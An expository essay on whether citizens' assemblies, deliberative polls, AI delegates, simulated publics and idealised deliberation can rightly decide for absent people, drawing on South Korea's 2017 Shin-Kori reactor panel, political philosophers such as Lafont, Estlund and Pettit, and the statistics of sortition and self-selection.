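# Deciding for People Who Are Absent: The Authority of Citizens' Assemblies, AI Delegates and Simulated Publics

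## What delegated deliberation is, and why its authority is in doubt

In delegated deliberation, a few people, or something that stands in for people, discuss an issue and reach a judgement on behalf of a larger public that does not take part. Governments have used the human version for decades. In *Citizen participation and deliberation*, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, counts 716 cases in 28 of its members between 1979 and 2023, involving more than 80,000 randomly selected citizens, or about 110 per case. *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) puts the worldwide total above 1,000, including some that museums, banks and pension funds ran for themselves. In newer experiments, AI agents deliberate instead.

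In 2017 a group of this kind decided whether South Korea would finish building two nuclear reactors. Moon Jae-in had won the presidency on a promise to phase out nuclear power, but Shin-Kori 5 and 6, near the city of Ulsan, were already 30% complete. Work stopped in July while a state commission organised a public debate. *South Korea to push ahead with nuclear power plants* (2017) reports that the government said in advance it would accept whatever the citizens' panel recommended. On 20 October the commission announced the vote of the 471 panellists, in a country of some 51 million people. They favoured completing the reactors by 59.5% to 40.5%, according to Jung (2017) in *Shin-Kori reactor construction gets go-ahead*. Moon accepted the result and asked those who had backed his pledge to halt construction to do the same, thanking the commission for "making the difficult choices on behalf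 of the people" (World Nuclear News, *South Korean president accepts public decision*).

### From question to dissolution

Most such processes follow the same course. A convenor, usually a public authority, sets up the body and frames its question. Somebody chooses the members, often by lottery (sortition). The members read, hear experts and discuss, then reach a conclusion by voting or agreeing on a text. A decision-maker then decides what, if anything, to do with the conclusion, a step usually called uptake. Then the body dissolves. Permanent bodies exist, but the OECD found only 19.

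At several of these steps, somebody makes a choice that the final vote does not reveal. The Korean panel voted on two part-built reactors. Moon kept decisions about the rest of nuclear policy for himself, and he ruled out any further new reactors in the same statement that accepted the panel's result. In the *De Gruyter Handbook of Citizens’ Assemblies* (edited by Reuchamps, Vrydagh and Welp, 2023), the political theorist Pierre-Étienne Vandamme lists the places where organisers can bias a result, deliberately or by accident: the framing of the question, the governing committee, the sample of members and the choice of experts. Software does not remove the problem. *Can AI agents make law?* (2026) describes how debates among AI agents might help in drafting law, but acknowledges that someone must still decide what the agents debate.

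These bodies differ most in how far their recommendations are followed. The philosopher Cristina Lafont, in another chapter of the handbook, observes that convenors mostly use them for advice on issues the convenors choose, and face little public pressure if they ignore it. South Korea was unusual in promising to follow the recommendation before anyone knew what it would be.

### Five forms

The two established forms are mini-publics, which are groups of ordinary people chosen at least partly by lot to meet and deliberate on a public question. A citizens' assembly is a mini-public that meets over several sessions, hears evidence and votes on recommendations. Researchers often use the name for groups of at least a hundred members that meet over a series of weekends, though Julien Vrydagh's introduction to the handbook applies it to any inclusive group of lay citizens who deliberate to influence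 public decisions.

A deliberative poll, by contrast, measures considered opinion, meaning the views people hold after learning about an issue and discussing it. James Fishkin, now at Stanford, devised the method in 1988. Pollsters survey a random sample, then invite its members to a weekend of balanced briefing papers, small-group discussion and questions to competing experts. Participants don't have to reach agreement. Afterwards, the pollsters ask the original questions again and compare the answers, which can differ widely. In a 2011 poll on Korean unification, support for continuing humanitarian aid to the North regardless of the nuclear issue rose from 43% to 78%. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* makes the strong claim that such shifts represent the conclusions the whole public would reach if it had the chance to become better informed and more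 engaged.

Real cases can have features of both. The Shin-Kori panel answered surveys in several waves, as in a deliberative poll, but its last answer served as a decision.

An AI delegate is an agent that takes part in a deliberation for an identified person who has instructed it. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *Habermolt*, describe a public website where an agent interviews its user, keeps a written memory of the user's views, and contributes opinions to debates while the user is away. The user can later edit or withdraw what the agent wrote. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tried a similar arrangement with 746 people, whose agents helped divide a budget for AI safety. Some advocates of citizens' assemblies object to the idea. Chwalisz and colleagues think much of an assembly's value lies in the practice its members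 get at reasoning and listening, which they lose when an agent argues in their place.

In a simulated public, a language model plays personas, characters based on written descriptions, who stand in for people nobody asked. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, built one from the Korean case using the survey records of 498 real respondents. The simulation reproduced neither the panel's opening opinions nor how they changed.

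Idealised deliberation is the furthest removed from actual people. A theorist imagines, or a computer works out, how people would reflect under better conditions, but those people never do so themselves. One model is the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's "ideal speech situation", a debate free of coercion in which only the better argument counts. *Can AI agents make law?* suggests that groups of AI personas might one day recreate it, to test whether such debates converge on a shared minimum such as human rights. Any authority that idealised deliberation has over real people must rest on hypothetical consent, which is agreement they would have given under stated conditions but have not given.

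| Form | Who takes part | Were the people represented asked? | Can they correct the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' assembly | Dozens to a few hundred people, mostly chosen by lot | Only the members | Not directly; they can petition, lobby or vote afterwards |
| Deliberative poll | A random sample, often 200 people or more | Only the sample | Not directly; same remedies |
| AI delegates | AI agents, one for each person | Yes, through an interview or instructions | Each person can correct their own agent, if the platform allows it |
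| Simulated public | Personas played by a model | No | No |
| Idealised deliberation | Nobody, or a model of better reasoners | No | No |

The "yes" for AI delegates needs a qualification, because on Habermolt an agent can join a debate using only its stored memory. Its user may have answered general questions months earlier and never heard of the topic under discussion. People who have no agent are in the same position as everyone outside a citizens' assembly. They are outsiders, meaning people whom a conclusion binds or affects but who had no part in reaching it.

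### Authority, and two senses of legitimacy

Authority here means a right to decide that gives others a duty to comply, or at least not to obstruct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Authority* distinguishes it from power, which is the ability to get one's way through threats and offers and requires no right. Authority also differs from expertise, because a political authority is normally supposed to give people reasons to act, while an expert gives them reasons to believe something and they remain free to ignore the advice.

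Accounts of political authority vary in strength. On the weakest account, an authority is merely justified in coercing people, as an army may be when it occupies territory after a just war. The inhabitants may have no duty to the army and may be justified in trying to escape. A stronger account gives people a duty not to interfere, or a duty to obey. The strongest adds that they owe this obedience to the authority itself because of who issued the command, whatever they think of its merits. For the Shin-Kori reactors, the duty not to interfere matters most, because the decision ordered ordinary citizens to do very little but required opponents to let construction go ahead.

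A panel that only recommends has the standing of an adviser. But the Korean government's promise made the advice of 471 people work much like a command, even though the state kept the legal power. Moon likewise asked his own voters to accept the outcome, even if they still thought the reactors were a mistake. Whether he was entitled to ask this is a question of legitimacy, a word with two senses that are easily confused.

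Normative legitimacy is the moral justification of a power to make decisions for others. Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that a decision was fairly made and that they should accept it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) traces the second sense to the sociologist Max Weber, for whom a regime was legitimate if its participants had faith in it. Surveys can measure that faith, but they cannot establish moral justification. Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022), in *Scaling Up?*, ran an experiment in Ireland to test how a mini-public affects people's view of a decision when the authorities follow its recommendations and when they do not. Some theorists think the two senses of legitimacy are closer than this distinction suggests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Beetham holds that power is legitimate when it can be justified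 in terms of people's beliefs, which requires more than people believing that it is legitimate.

In January 2018, Ireland's national Citizens' Assembly voted on how the country should hold referendums. Recruiters were supposed to knock on doors in randomly chosen areas, but one had used the telephone to find seven of the people who voted, going through friends and family. The Assembly's staff discovered this in a random check, and the Citizens' Assembly (2018) announced that it could no longer determine the majority view on four questions. Two of the four proposals had passed with 52% and 51%, so seven votes could easily have decided them.

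Until the check, outsiders who trusted those results because they thought a proper lottery had chosen the voters were wrong about the lottery, so their confidence was unjustified, however strong it was. Disclosure may then have lowered public confidence even as the justification for it improved, since the Assembly gave people a reason to doubt it just when it had removed the seven members and corrected the record.

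Something similar could happen with AI delegates. Anthis and colleagues' participants rated the process as fair. In the researchers' separate simulations with invented personas, agents pulled the group's budget closer to their personas' wishes when the personas had told them to write longer messages or be less cooperative. The human trial used more restrained instructions, so the simulations are not evidence that any of the 746 participants got an unequal hearing, but participants' fairness ratings would be a poor way to detect one.

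### Three gaps between a conclusion and its public

Representation of any kind means that decisions are made for people rather than by them, which Low and colleagues call a "legitimacy gap". In delegated deliberation, this gap is worth splitting into three, because closing one can leave the others open.

The most obvious gap is that outsiders did not take part. Many deliberative democrats hold that a law is legitimate to the extent that everyone it affects can join the deliberation behind it, but the Korean panel contained roughly one person in 110,000. Those left out also had unequal stakes. The Diplomat's *South Korea’s Nuclear Energy Debate* (2017) criticised the process for allowing too little time and giving too little consideration to residents around the plant. A national lottery gives such residents seats in proportion to their numbers, regardless of how much they stand to lose. In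 reply, Michael MacKenzie argues in the handbook that elections also serve some people badly, including migrants and future generations. Members chosen by lot have no organised constituency to please, so MacKenzie argues that they are freer to consider those people's interests, while granting that nothing guarantees they will.

Even if the members of a mini-public do their best for everyone, outsiders might have reached a different view. The usual defence of mini-publics is that the members are like the rest of us, so their informed judgement is what ours would have been. Lafont replies that a faithful sample of a divided society reproduces its divisions. In the Korean case, about 190 panellists heard the same evidence as the majority and reached the opposite conclusion. Outsiders cannot know which group they would have joined, so accepting the result simply because the panel reached it is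 what Lafont calls blind deference. Outsiders can also disagree openly, as in Leicester, England, where a citizens' jury on hospital restructuring recommended one course while a petition with 150,000 signatures demanded another.

Lafont's argument is strong against the claim that the panel shows what any particular outsider would have thought, but weaker against the Stanford lab's claim about the public as a whole. If the 471 had been a simple random draw, the margin of error on 59.5% would be about 4.4 percentage points, and most South Koreans, given the same briefings and discussions, would probably also have voted to finish the reactors. That inference depends on the briefings being sound and on the people who agreed to attend resembling those who did not. Even if it holds, opponents of finishing the reactors still disagree and need some other reason to accept the decision.

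The last gap is that nobody may be left to answer for the result after the vote. Vandamme explains accountability as having, at minimum, to explain and justify what one did, and often facing a sanction as well. Members of a mini-public do not stand for re-election, and once they have gone home, outsiders have no body to question or dismiss. Vandamme therefore looks to the organisers, who made the design choices and usually claim that the panel speaks for the public. When the convenor is an elected government, voters can punish it. In South Korea, they could punish President Moon only indirectly, through his party, because presidents there serve a single term.

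The difficulty is worse with a simulated public. The personas were never answerable to anyone, and the people they imitate cannot see, sanction or correct the system, as Low and colleagues point out. Their own platform avoids dissolution by giving debates no automatic end and recalculating the winning statement whenever a user edits an agent's contribution. Users can therefore still object, but the result is never quite final, and a government with two part-built reactors needs a final result.

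## Where the authority to decide for absent people could come from

In November 2017, someone in Ulsan who still thought the reactors were a mistake could have heard four arguments for accepting the panel's decision. The first was that an elected president had given the panel the job. The second was that the panellists were ordinary South Koreans, who concluded what South Koreans in general would have concluded. The third was that they had studied the question, so they were likely to be right. The fourth was that they had reasons that even an opponent could accept, or at least argue with. Political philosophers have developed each argument into a theory of why some people may decide for others, and critics dispute a step in each theory.

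### Authorisation

The simplest argument is that the state delegates its authority. An elected government has the right to decide whether to build a reactor. Whoever has a right to decide may also choose how to decide, and so may hand the question to someone else. Moon's government handed it to the panel and promised to accept the answer, so the panel's conclusion carries the government's authority.

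It is doubtful that people can hand their authority to decide to someone else. In *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, the political philosopher Philip Pettit recounts how the classic theorists disagreed about this. Hobbes allowed a sovereign assembly to transfer its power to a committee or a monarch, Locke thought a majority could always take the power back, and Rousseau denied that such a transfer was ever acceptable. Pettit adds that agreeing to an arrangement does not protect people inside it. For example, a foreigner might accept slavery in order to live in ancient Rome, but would still be a slave.

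Lafont (2020), in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, makes a similar point against the political theorist Jane Mansbridge, who gives weight to citizens' right to withdraw an authorisation. Lafont argues that citizens who let a dictator make every political decision would not be living in a democracy, even if they could change their minds later. This is a strong objection to a permanent assembly with wide powers, but a weaker one to a panel that answers one question about two reactors while the government keeps its legal powers and voters keep their votes.

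Authorisation has other limits. A panel can inherit only the authority its convenor has, and most people never agreed to be governed by their state. Locke held that they consent by enjoying its benefits. The philosopher David Estlund replies in *Democratic Authority* (2007) that people could then consent without knowing it, which defeats the purpose of asking for consent. Authorisation also doesn't explain why anyone should use a panel. Moon had the same legal power to promise to follow a coin toss, but few opponents would have felt bound by the result.

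### Likeness to the public

Fishkin's case for deliberative polling gives a reason to prefer the panel. If the sample's opinions after deliberating are roughly what the whole public would think if it deliberated too, and if what the public would think on reflection ought to guide a democracy, then the sample's conclusion ought to guide it too.

Lafont (2017) rejects that conclusion even if the sample does show what the public would think. *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?* describes the two attractions of a mini-public as a mirror and a filter. It mirrors the public because its members are a cross-section, and it filters their casual opinions into considered ones. But if the filter works, members change their minds while everyone else's opinions stay the same, so by the time they vote, they no longer resemble the public. If they then claimed to be the voice of the people, that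 would be "a clear case of usurpation", and it would be hard to spot because they did resemble the people when they started.

In a 2011 deliberative poll in Japan, support for moving to privately invested pensions fell from 69% of the sample before deliberation to 29% afterwards. A government that dropped the idea because of the second figure would have been following a majority that existed only among the participants.

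Lafont thinks advocates cannot justify a panel's authority by either the quality of its conclusions or its representativeness. If they appeal to quality, they have no reason to restrict the panel to citizens. Foreigners might bring useful perspectives, and excluding people with a stake in the issue, as courts do when they choose juries, might make the panel fairer. A cross-section of citizens is very unlikely to always give the best answers. The same reasoning would count against letting uninformed people vote in elections. If advocates appeal to representativeness instead, a faithful sample is as divided as the public, and someone who trusts Oxfam on poverty cannot also trust the Chamber of Commerce when it recommends the opposite.

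This position rests on the idea that people govern themselves only if they can come to endorse the laws as their own, so a public that must obey a panel without having heard or accepted its reasons is not governing itself.

Pettit suggested that a commission including a cross-section of the people should oversee criminal sentencing, so that politicians could not exploit public anger after a shocking crime. Lafont predicts that a public which has argued an issue through will be better protected against such politicians. Most Europeans have decided against the death penalty, so a politician gains little by calling for it. But the history supports this argument less than it seems to, because France abolished the death penalty in 1981, when polls showed that most people wanted to keep it, and public opinion changed afterwards.

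### What makes deference blind

Lafont's critics read "blind deference" in several ways, so she later distinguished three kinds. Deference is politically blind when people have no reason to expect the decision to match the one they would have made themselves with the relevant information. Her example is a voter who picks a candidate by tossing a coin. Deference is reflectively blind when people have no reason at all to defer to the particular agent making the decision, and informationally blind when they know nothing about the issue.

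A South Korean who knew nothing about reactors but followed an environmental group whose aims she shared would be only informationally blind, which Lafont does not object to. If she instead accepted the panel's verdict because its members had studied the evidence, she would have a reason for deferring, so she would not be reflectively blind. Lafont would still call her politically blind, the only kind of blindness Lafont's objection is about, because studying the evidence does not make the panel share her values.

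Blind deference is also easier to avoid than Lafont allows. On her definition, deference is not blind if a person has any reason to expect agreement, even a weak one. A person with no view on nuclear power, and no idea how their values differed from other people's, was more likely to have ended up with the panel's 59.5% majority than with its 40.5% minority. Lafont denies that citizens have more reason to identify with a mini-public's majority than with its minority. Yet she agrees that deference is not blind in a very similar case, which the philosopher Robert Goodin put to her in *Between Full Endorsement and Blind Deference* (2020). Goodin's citizen abides by majority votes because of a theorem, proved by Douglas Rae and Michael Taylor in 1969, that under certain conditions majority rule gives people their way more often than any other rule.

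Her objection still applies to people who know that their values are unusual, such as a lifelong opponent of nuclear power, and a panel most needs authority over these people.

### Can outsiders defer with their eyes open?

Goodin himself thinks deference stops being blind once people use their judgement to decide whom to follow. Passengers on a sinking ship, for example, obey the captain because they judge that somebody has to coordinate the escape. Before Australia's 1999 referendum on becoming a republic, many participants in a deliberative poll started out opposed to letting parliament choose the president and ended up in favour. They had concluded that only political parties could mount a national campaign, so a direct election would probably produce a party politician. Goodin thinks a television viewer who learned of this could reasonably change sides too.

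Lafont answers that people do not make a verdict their own just by believing it is correct. A majority might permit gene editing of embryos because it thinks the technique is harmless, or because it thinks the benefits outweigh serious risks, and those reasons lead to different conclusions about other policies. This is a good objection when outsiders hear only the verdict, but the Australian viewers could also hear the reason. Goodin himself concedes a more important limit, that nothing in his argument justifies demanding deference from people who do not accept it. The argument explains only why willing outsiders may follow a panel.

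The political scientists André Bächtiger and Saskia Goldberg, who say they would happily use mini-publics as a guide, propose "semi-blind" deference, in which how much people should check a panel's recommendation depends on the type of issue, how strongly they already feel, whether the panel agrees with them, and how united the panel is. If 70% of a panel confirms what someone was already inclined to think, that person can accept the recommendation without much study. If the panel contradicts them, or splits 52 to 48, they should look at its arguments and at other sources. Lafont finds this sensible but says it hardly counts as deference, because people either follow the opinion they already have or form their own.

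The harder case is the citizen who has no opinion and votes as the panel recommends. Bächtiger and Goldberg would let some public-spirited people do this almost blindly. Lafont objects that this could inflate support for a proposal from 65% to 80% and mislead everyone about how many people had been persuaded. In any case, semi-blind deference is advice to citizens on how to treat a recommendation. Under that advice, committed opponents of the Korean reactors should have studied the panel's arguments but could still have rejected its conclusion.

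Fishkin accepts Lafont's description of the gap but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that the exercise is meant to show what people think once they have considered a question, so its result should differ from an ordinary poll, just as a jury's verdict should depend on the trial and not on what jurors thought beforehand. When Japan had to act on pensions, its government could follow a majority that had barely thought about the subject or one that had realised each worker would carry the investment risk.

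This argument is convincing about which opinion a government should listen to, but it does not show that the panel should make the final decision. A government could also publish the panel's reasons and then hold a referendum. The jury comparison even weakens the claim that a panel has authority because it resembles the public, since people accept verdicts mainly because the jurors heard the evidence. Fishkin's longer-term answer, developed with the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman, is Deliberation Day, a national holiday on which the state would pay every voter to deliberate locally. Few people would then be bound by deliberation they took no part in, but no country has tried it.

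Other defenders of binding mini-publics deny that deliberation turns members into an elite. They argue that many people inform themselves and remain ordinary citizens, and that panellists soon return to ordinary life under the rules they made. They add that everyone had the same chance of selection, and that members can be required to explain themselves, as officials chosen by lot in ancient Athens were at the end of their terms. Much of this misses Lafont's point, which concerns members' opinions more than their status. The charge of a double standard is harder for her to answer, because she defends constitutional courts, whose judges can strike down laws and are less representative than any citizens' panel.

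Lafont defends courts because any citizen can bring a case and the losers receive written reasons, which they can use to challenge the ruling later. If so, a panel that citizens could convene and that published its reasons should pass the same test. Lafont goes some way towards accepting this. She welcomes a proposal for citizen-initiated assemblies that would have to approve a measure before it went to parliament, and says she opposes only decision-making power that bypasses the public. The dispute is then largely about how a panel is connected to the rest of the public.

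### Quality of judgement

Good judgement is not enough to give a panel authority over other people, as Estlund's work explains. If the panel was more likely than anyone else to be right about the reactors, people who wanted the right answer had a reason to follow it, seemingly even if the panel did not resemble them at all. But Estlund calls inferring authority from knowledge the "expert/boss fallacy", and asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Even a doctor who knows what a patient needs gets the right to operate mainly from the patient's consent.

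Estlund's explanation is that people can reasonably disagree about who the experts are. Suppose one religion is true and its leaders know how a country should be run. People outside that religion reasonably doubt this, and Estlund thinks their doubt blocks the leaders' claim to rule, even though the doubters are mistaken. He holds that a justification for power must be acceptable to every "qualified" point of view. Many false views are qualified, but some are excluded because they carry no moral weight, such as the belief that one race has a right to rule others.

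The same test counts against giving educated people extra votes, as John Stuart Mill recommended. The philosopher Thomas Christiano objects that unequal votes would publicly treat some people's interests as less important. Estlund (2009) thinks, in *On Christiano’s The Constitution of Equality*, that this misidentifies the problem, because a country could give graduates extra votes while sincerely trying to serve everyone equally. The scheme fails because reasonable people can deny that graduates judge better.

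Estlund still thinks the quality of decisions matters. If only fairness mattered, a coin toss would do as well as an election, because no one would have more influence over it than anyone else. His theory, epistemic proceduralism, holds that some laws are more just than others, and that democratic discussion and voting tend to produce the better ones more often than chance would. He conjectures that no undemocratic method could do better in a way acceptable to all qualified views. People offered such a system would be wrong to refuse it, he argues, and a wrongful refusal has no force, so the system has authority over them as if they had agreed. He calls this "normative consent", a form of hypothetical consent.

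The model for this authority is a jury trial. A verdict binds because juries tend to get things right, and it still binds when a jury makes a mistake. Jailers may not free a prisoner because they privately think the jury was wrong, though a jury that decided at random would not bind them in this way. Similarly, someone whose tax bill is unjustly high still owes the tax if a working democracy aired and answered their objections, provided the injustice is not too severe.

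The step about refusal is the most open to objection. Estlund admits that a refusal normally counts even when it is wrong. If someone wrongly refuses to lend a car, nobody may take it. He thinks authority is different because it only gives people an obligation and does not touch their bodies or property. A critic can fairly reply that obligations imposed by strangers are among the things people most want the power to refuse.

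How reliable would a panel have to be? A theorem published by the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785 seems to promise a lot. Suppose that each of *n* voters, with *n* odd, independently has a probability *p* of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. The majority is right with probability

P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. If *p* is above one half, P approaches certainty as the group grows. It gets there slowly when voters are only just better than chance. Estlund's illustration has 1,000 people who are each right 51% of the time, and he describes their majority as almost certain to be right, but the formula gives about 73%. For a panel of 471 it gives 67%. If each member were right only 49% of the time, the panel would be right about a third of the time and a larger one would do worse.

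Estlund does not base his theory on the theorem. People with systematic prejudices can do worse than chance, and a vote between two options helps little if a better one is missing. He relies on the more modest hope that people who reason together and aim at justice will do somewhat better than chance.

Estlund's argument may not support a panel in particular, because he defends a whole democratic system in which everybody may speak and vote. A panel that replaced part of that system would need to judge better than parliament or a referendum, and the claim that it does would have to be acceptable to all qualified points of view. Reasonable people may doubt that claim if they distrust the briefings or whoever chose the experts.

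### Justification to those who must obey

Estlund asks whether people could accept the case for a procedure, whereas Lafont argues that those who impose a law owe the others reasons for it, because laws coerce people who have an equal right to make them. Those reasons have to address the views people actually hold, including views the majority thinks foolish. Lafont's example is a mother who forbids her son to text while driving. Even if she is right, she owes him an answer to his objections, because only then could he come to follow the rule of his own accord.

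Lafont does not require everyone to be convinced. In *A militant defence of democracy* (2020), she accepts that a decision can be legitimate even if it is wrong, provided citizens can see it as reasonable. On this view, democracy is rule by considered public opinion rather than by whichever opinion is true. Putting the reasons on record helps the losing side, who can later challenge those reasons in a way they could not challenge a bare vote.

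This means panels have to give their reasons as well as a headline percentage. The 59.5% who voted to finish the reactors may have been thinking of cheap electricity, the money already spent or the climate, and opponents can't answer them without knowing which.

The weak point is the standard for what counts as a good enough reason. Christiano argues that if every reasonable objection could block a policy, the people who wanted the policy would have to live on terms they reasonably reject. Estlund answers that the burdens differ because passing a law coerces people and declining to pass one does not. That may work for his example, a law requiring employers to hire strictly on qualifications, but it helps little with Shin-Kori, where the state had to finish or abandon two half-built reactors and some reasonable people would have objected to either choice.

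### Popular control

Pettit thinks all of these grounds leave out what matters most, the people's control over the state. He starts from the republican idea that people are unfree whenever someone else has the power to interfere in their lives at will, even if that person is kind and never uses it, as with the slave of a gentle master. A state may therefore be efficient, reliable in its judgements and justifiable to reasonable citizens, and may choose its rulers by a fair lottery, but it still dominates its people if they do not control it.

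Pettit illustrates control with the example of someone who spends too much on impulsive weekend trips and gives a friend their passport, to be returned only at a week's notice. If the friend refuses to hand it over on a Friday, the friend is interfering, but on terms the traveller set. Citizens cannot each set terms for the state in this way, but they can share equally in a system of influence that pushes it to act on considerations everybody recognises as relevant.

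By Pettit's test, people have enough control if those who lose can see a decision as tough luck rather than the work of a hostile or unchecked will. Someone whose house loses value after a zoning decision, for example, should be able to see it that way. Residents near Ulsan who thought the process had given them too little consideration might not have been able to see the reactor vote as tough luck. Pettit offers no measure of how much influence is enough, and people who keep losing will probably demand more than people who keep winning.

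One of Pettit's thought experiments comes close to describing a perfect citizens' assembly. A committee governs, its members argue only from considerations that matter to everyone, and all its decisions are defensible in those terms. Pettit says that the committee still dominates the public, because nothing forces it to behave so well. His remedy is to surround it with elections, independent review, courts, a free press and protest. He still prefers appointed committees for some tasks, such as drawing electoral districts, because elected politicians have bad incentives.

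Control also changes the duties of a panel's critics. For Pettit, legitimacy creates a duty to keep one's opposition within the system, not a general duty to obey the law. Opposition within the system includes civil disobedience by people who accept the punishment. Opponents of the Shin-Kori reactors could therefore have kept campaigning against them without disrespecting a legitimate decision.

### Rule by lottery

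Supporters of sortition reply that elections give people much less control than this picture suggests. The philosopher Alexander Guerrero argues that voters know too little to hold politicians to account, and that wealthy interests capture politicians whom nobody is watching closely. Legislators chosen at random need no donors because they never run for office, and *A Lottocratic Political System Would Empower Ordinary People* (McManus, 2025), an interview with Guerrero, presents random selection as a way to break the power of economic elites.

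Guerrero calls the alternative lottocracy. Greene (2026), in *Lottocracy*, describes a system of 20 single-subject legislatures whose members are chosen by lot. According to Boston Review's *Lottocracy*, each legislature would have 450 members and 3,000 people would join across the system each year, which implies three-year terms. Guerrero accepts that such bodies might make inconsistent policies, fight over budgets and find it hard to trade concessions across subjects, but thinks better design could deal with these problems.

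Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, puts more weight on equality and diverse thinking. Elections favour people with money, confidence and connections, while a lottery gives everyone an equal chance at power. Landemore also argues that a group whose members think differently can solve problems better than a more expert group whose members think alike. She can respond to the complaint that people chosen by lottery represent nobody by pointing to France's citizens' convention on climate, where 65% said they were not speaking only for themselves.

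Critics doubt both the promised quality and the promised equality. Boston Review's critic finds Guerrero's case thorough but unconvincing. *Random Selection, Democracy and Citizen Expertise* (2024) argues that Guerrero fails to show that replacing elections would bring out more of what citizens know, though it supports using randomly selected assemblies alongside elected bodies. Lafont calls lottocracy "rule of the minority", and the odds of serving give her objection some support. With 3,000 places a year and roughly 265 million American adults, a person eligible for 60 years would have about one chance in 1,500 of ever serving. Everyone would have an equal chance, but nearly everyone would lose their vote for the legislature without ever serving in it.

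Even if Guerrero's criticism of elections is right, it doesn't settle whether people chosen by lottery have the authority to decide for absent people. If voters control politicians badly, that is a reason to look for better control, but a lottery alone gives voters no control over the members it selects. Because those members owe nothing to donors, there is good reason to let them investigate, propose and perhaps veto, while the public keeps some way of overruling them.

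### Which grounds an artificial body could use

Authorisation is the easiest source of authority to extend to software. A government could promise to follow the conclusion of a group of AI agents, just as Moon promised to follow a panel's, and its promise would be no more or less valid than his. A promise to follow a coin toss would be just as valid, though, so this is only a weak argument for the agents.

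The case for basing authority on good judgement could in principle extend to artificial bodies. Lafont objects to advocates of mini-publics that a concern for good answers gives no reason to admit only citizens, and by the same reasoning it gives no reason to admit only humans. But Estlund's question of why being right would make anyone the boss applies fully to an artificial body. Such a body could judge nuclear policy better than any panel and still lack authority if reasonable people doubted that its judgement was better, or that its makers had been fair. A good record on questions with checkable answers would not remove every such doubt, because people also disagree about what a good answer to a political question is.

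Likeness depends most on the members being fellow citizens, though a simulation could preserve part of it. If a simulation reliably predicted what people would think after deliberating, it could serve as evidence of considered opinion, as a sample does, and it would face Lafont's objection in the same form. But panellists also seem like "us" because they live under the result, have no sponsor, and hold places that any outsider might have held, and a simulation could not offer these things.

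An artificial body could help to justify a decision, because reasons can be good whoever thinks of them. But Goodin distinguishes showing that good reasons for a decision exist from giving the reasons that actually moved the decision-maker, and a fluent text generated alongside a conclusion might show only that good reasons exist. On Lafont's account, the duty to justify a law falls on the citizens who impose it on one another. Software is not a citizen, so some person or elected body would have to adopt the reasons and answer objections to them.

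Control depends on what the public can do to the deliberators, whether they are people or machines. Pettit imagines a state directed by a robot that has no will of its own and is designed to do everything citizens might wish. He dismisses the idea partly because he thinks no machine could keep up with changes in people's interests, a prediction that better machines might refute. His other objection applies however good the machines become. Somebody has to decide to install the robot, and unless people can later question and reverse that decision, each new generation will live under the will of those who chose the robot.

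## How the deliberators are chosen

If a panel claims to speak for the public because it resembles the public, the resemblance has to be real. The lottery is meant to ensure this and to give everyone a chance of serving. But most people who are invited decline, so organisers draw the panel only from the few who accept.

### Invitations and volunteers

Organisers usually select members in two stages. First, they invite thousands of randomly chosen people, and those willing to serve reply with details such as their age, sex, region and education, and sometimes their political views. A computer then draws the panel at random from this pool of volunteers, subject to quotas. For example, a 40-member panel might need between 19 and 21 women. According to *Citizens' assembly on public services with AI*, organisers in North Rhine-Westphalia invited 5,000 residents aged 16 and over to fill 80 seats,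 and aimed to match the German state's population by age, gender, origin, education and size of community.

Acceptance rates are low. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies*, give 2% to 5% as typical. In Brussels, 377 of 8,000 invited residents agreed to join a panel on transport, as Devillers, Vrydagh and colleagues report in *Invited but not selected*. Many people who accept and win a place then fail to turn up. Germann (2025), in *Mini-Publics, (Lack of) Representativeness, and Legitimacy Beliefs*, gives both rates for three well-known bodies:

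| Body | Share of invited people who agreed | Share of selected people who attended |
|---|---|---|
| G1000, Belgium | 3% | 70% |
| Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform, British Columbia | 7% | 63% |
| Civic Forum, Netherlands | 8% | 52% |

People who accept an invitation differ from those who refuse. Mini-publics often have too many men, older people and highly educated people, whose shares commonly differ from those in the population by 5 to 20 percentage points. Quotas can close much of this gap. For the Swiss Citizens' Assembly of 2025, 2,004 people registered, and men, educated people and frequent voters were overrepresented among them. According to the University of Zurich's *Composition*, the second lottery largely corrected this, though people who rarely vote or left education early remained slightly underrepresented.

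Quotas can correct only for differences that organisers measure. In 2023 the Austrian government invited 14,999 people to nine one-day assemblies on its handling of the pandemic. Bechtold, Gangl and colleagues (2024), in *Representative Personalities?*, found that those who came believed more strongly than other Austrians that their own actions shape what happens to them. People who feel powerless were therefore underrepresented, and they may well have judged the government's handling differently. The researchers also tested three versions of the invitation. A letter stressing that people's personal perspectives mattered attracted more applicants and narrowed the personality gap, compared with the standard letter, which asked for ideas and solutions.

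### What a larger panel can correct

Suppose everyone accepted their invitation and 55% of the public would back a proposal after deliberating. A random panel of 101 would then have a majority in favour about 84% of the time. It would contain 55.6 supporters on average, but the number would typically vary by about five either way, so it would sometimes fall below the 51 needed. Chance errors like this are less likely in larger panels. With 501 members, the average would be 275.6 supporters and the typical variation about 11, so the panel would reach a majority of 251 about 99% of the time.

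A larger panel does not reduce the errors caused by self-selection. If organisers invite 10,000 people from a public evenly split on a proposal, and 6% of supporters but only 3% of opponents accept, the pool will have 300 supporters and 150 opponents. A panel of 101 drawn at random from this pool would almost always favour the proposal, and a larger panel would be even more likely to. When supporters are twice as likely to accept, any proposal that more than a third of the public supports has a majority in the pool.

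Whether quotas fix this depends on why supporters volunteer more often. If the only reason is that more of them are graduates, and graduates are more likely to volunteer, a quota for graduates solves the problem. But if supporters are twice as likely to volunteer as opponents, among graduates and non-graduates alike, a panel with the right number of graduates will still lean towards the proposal.

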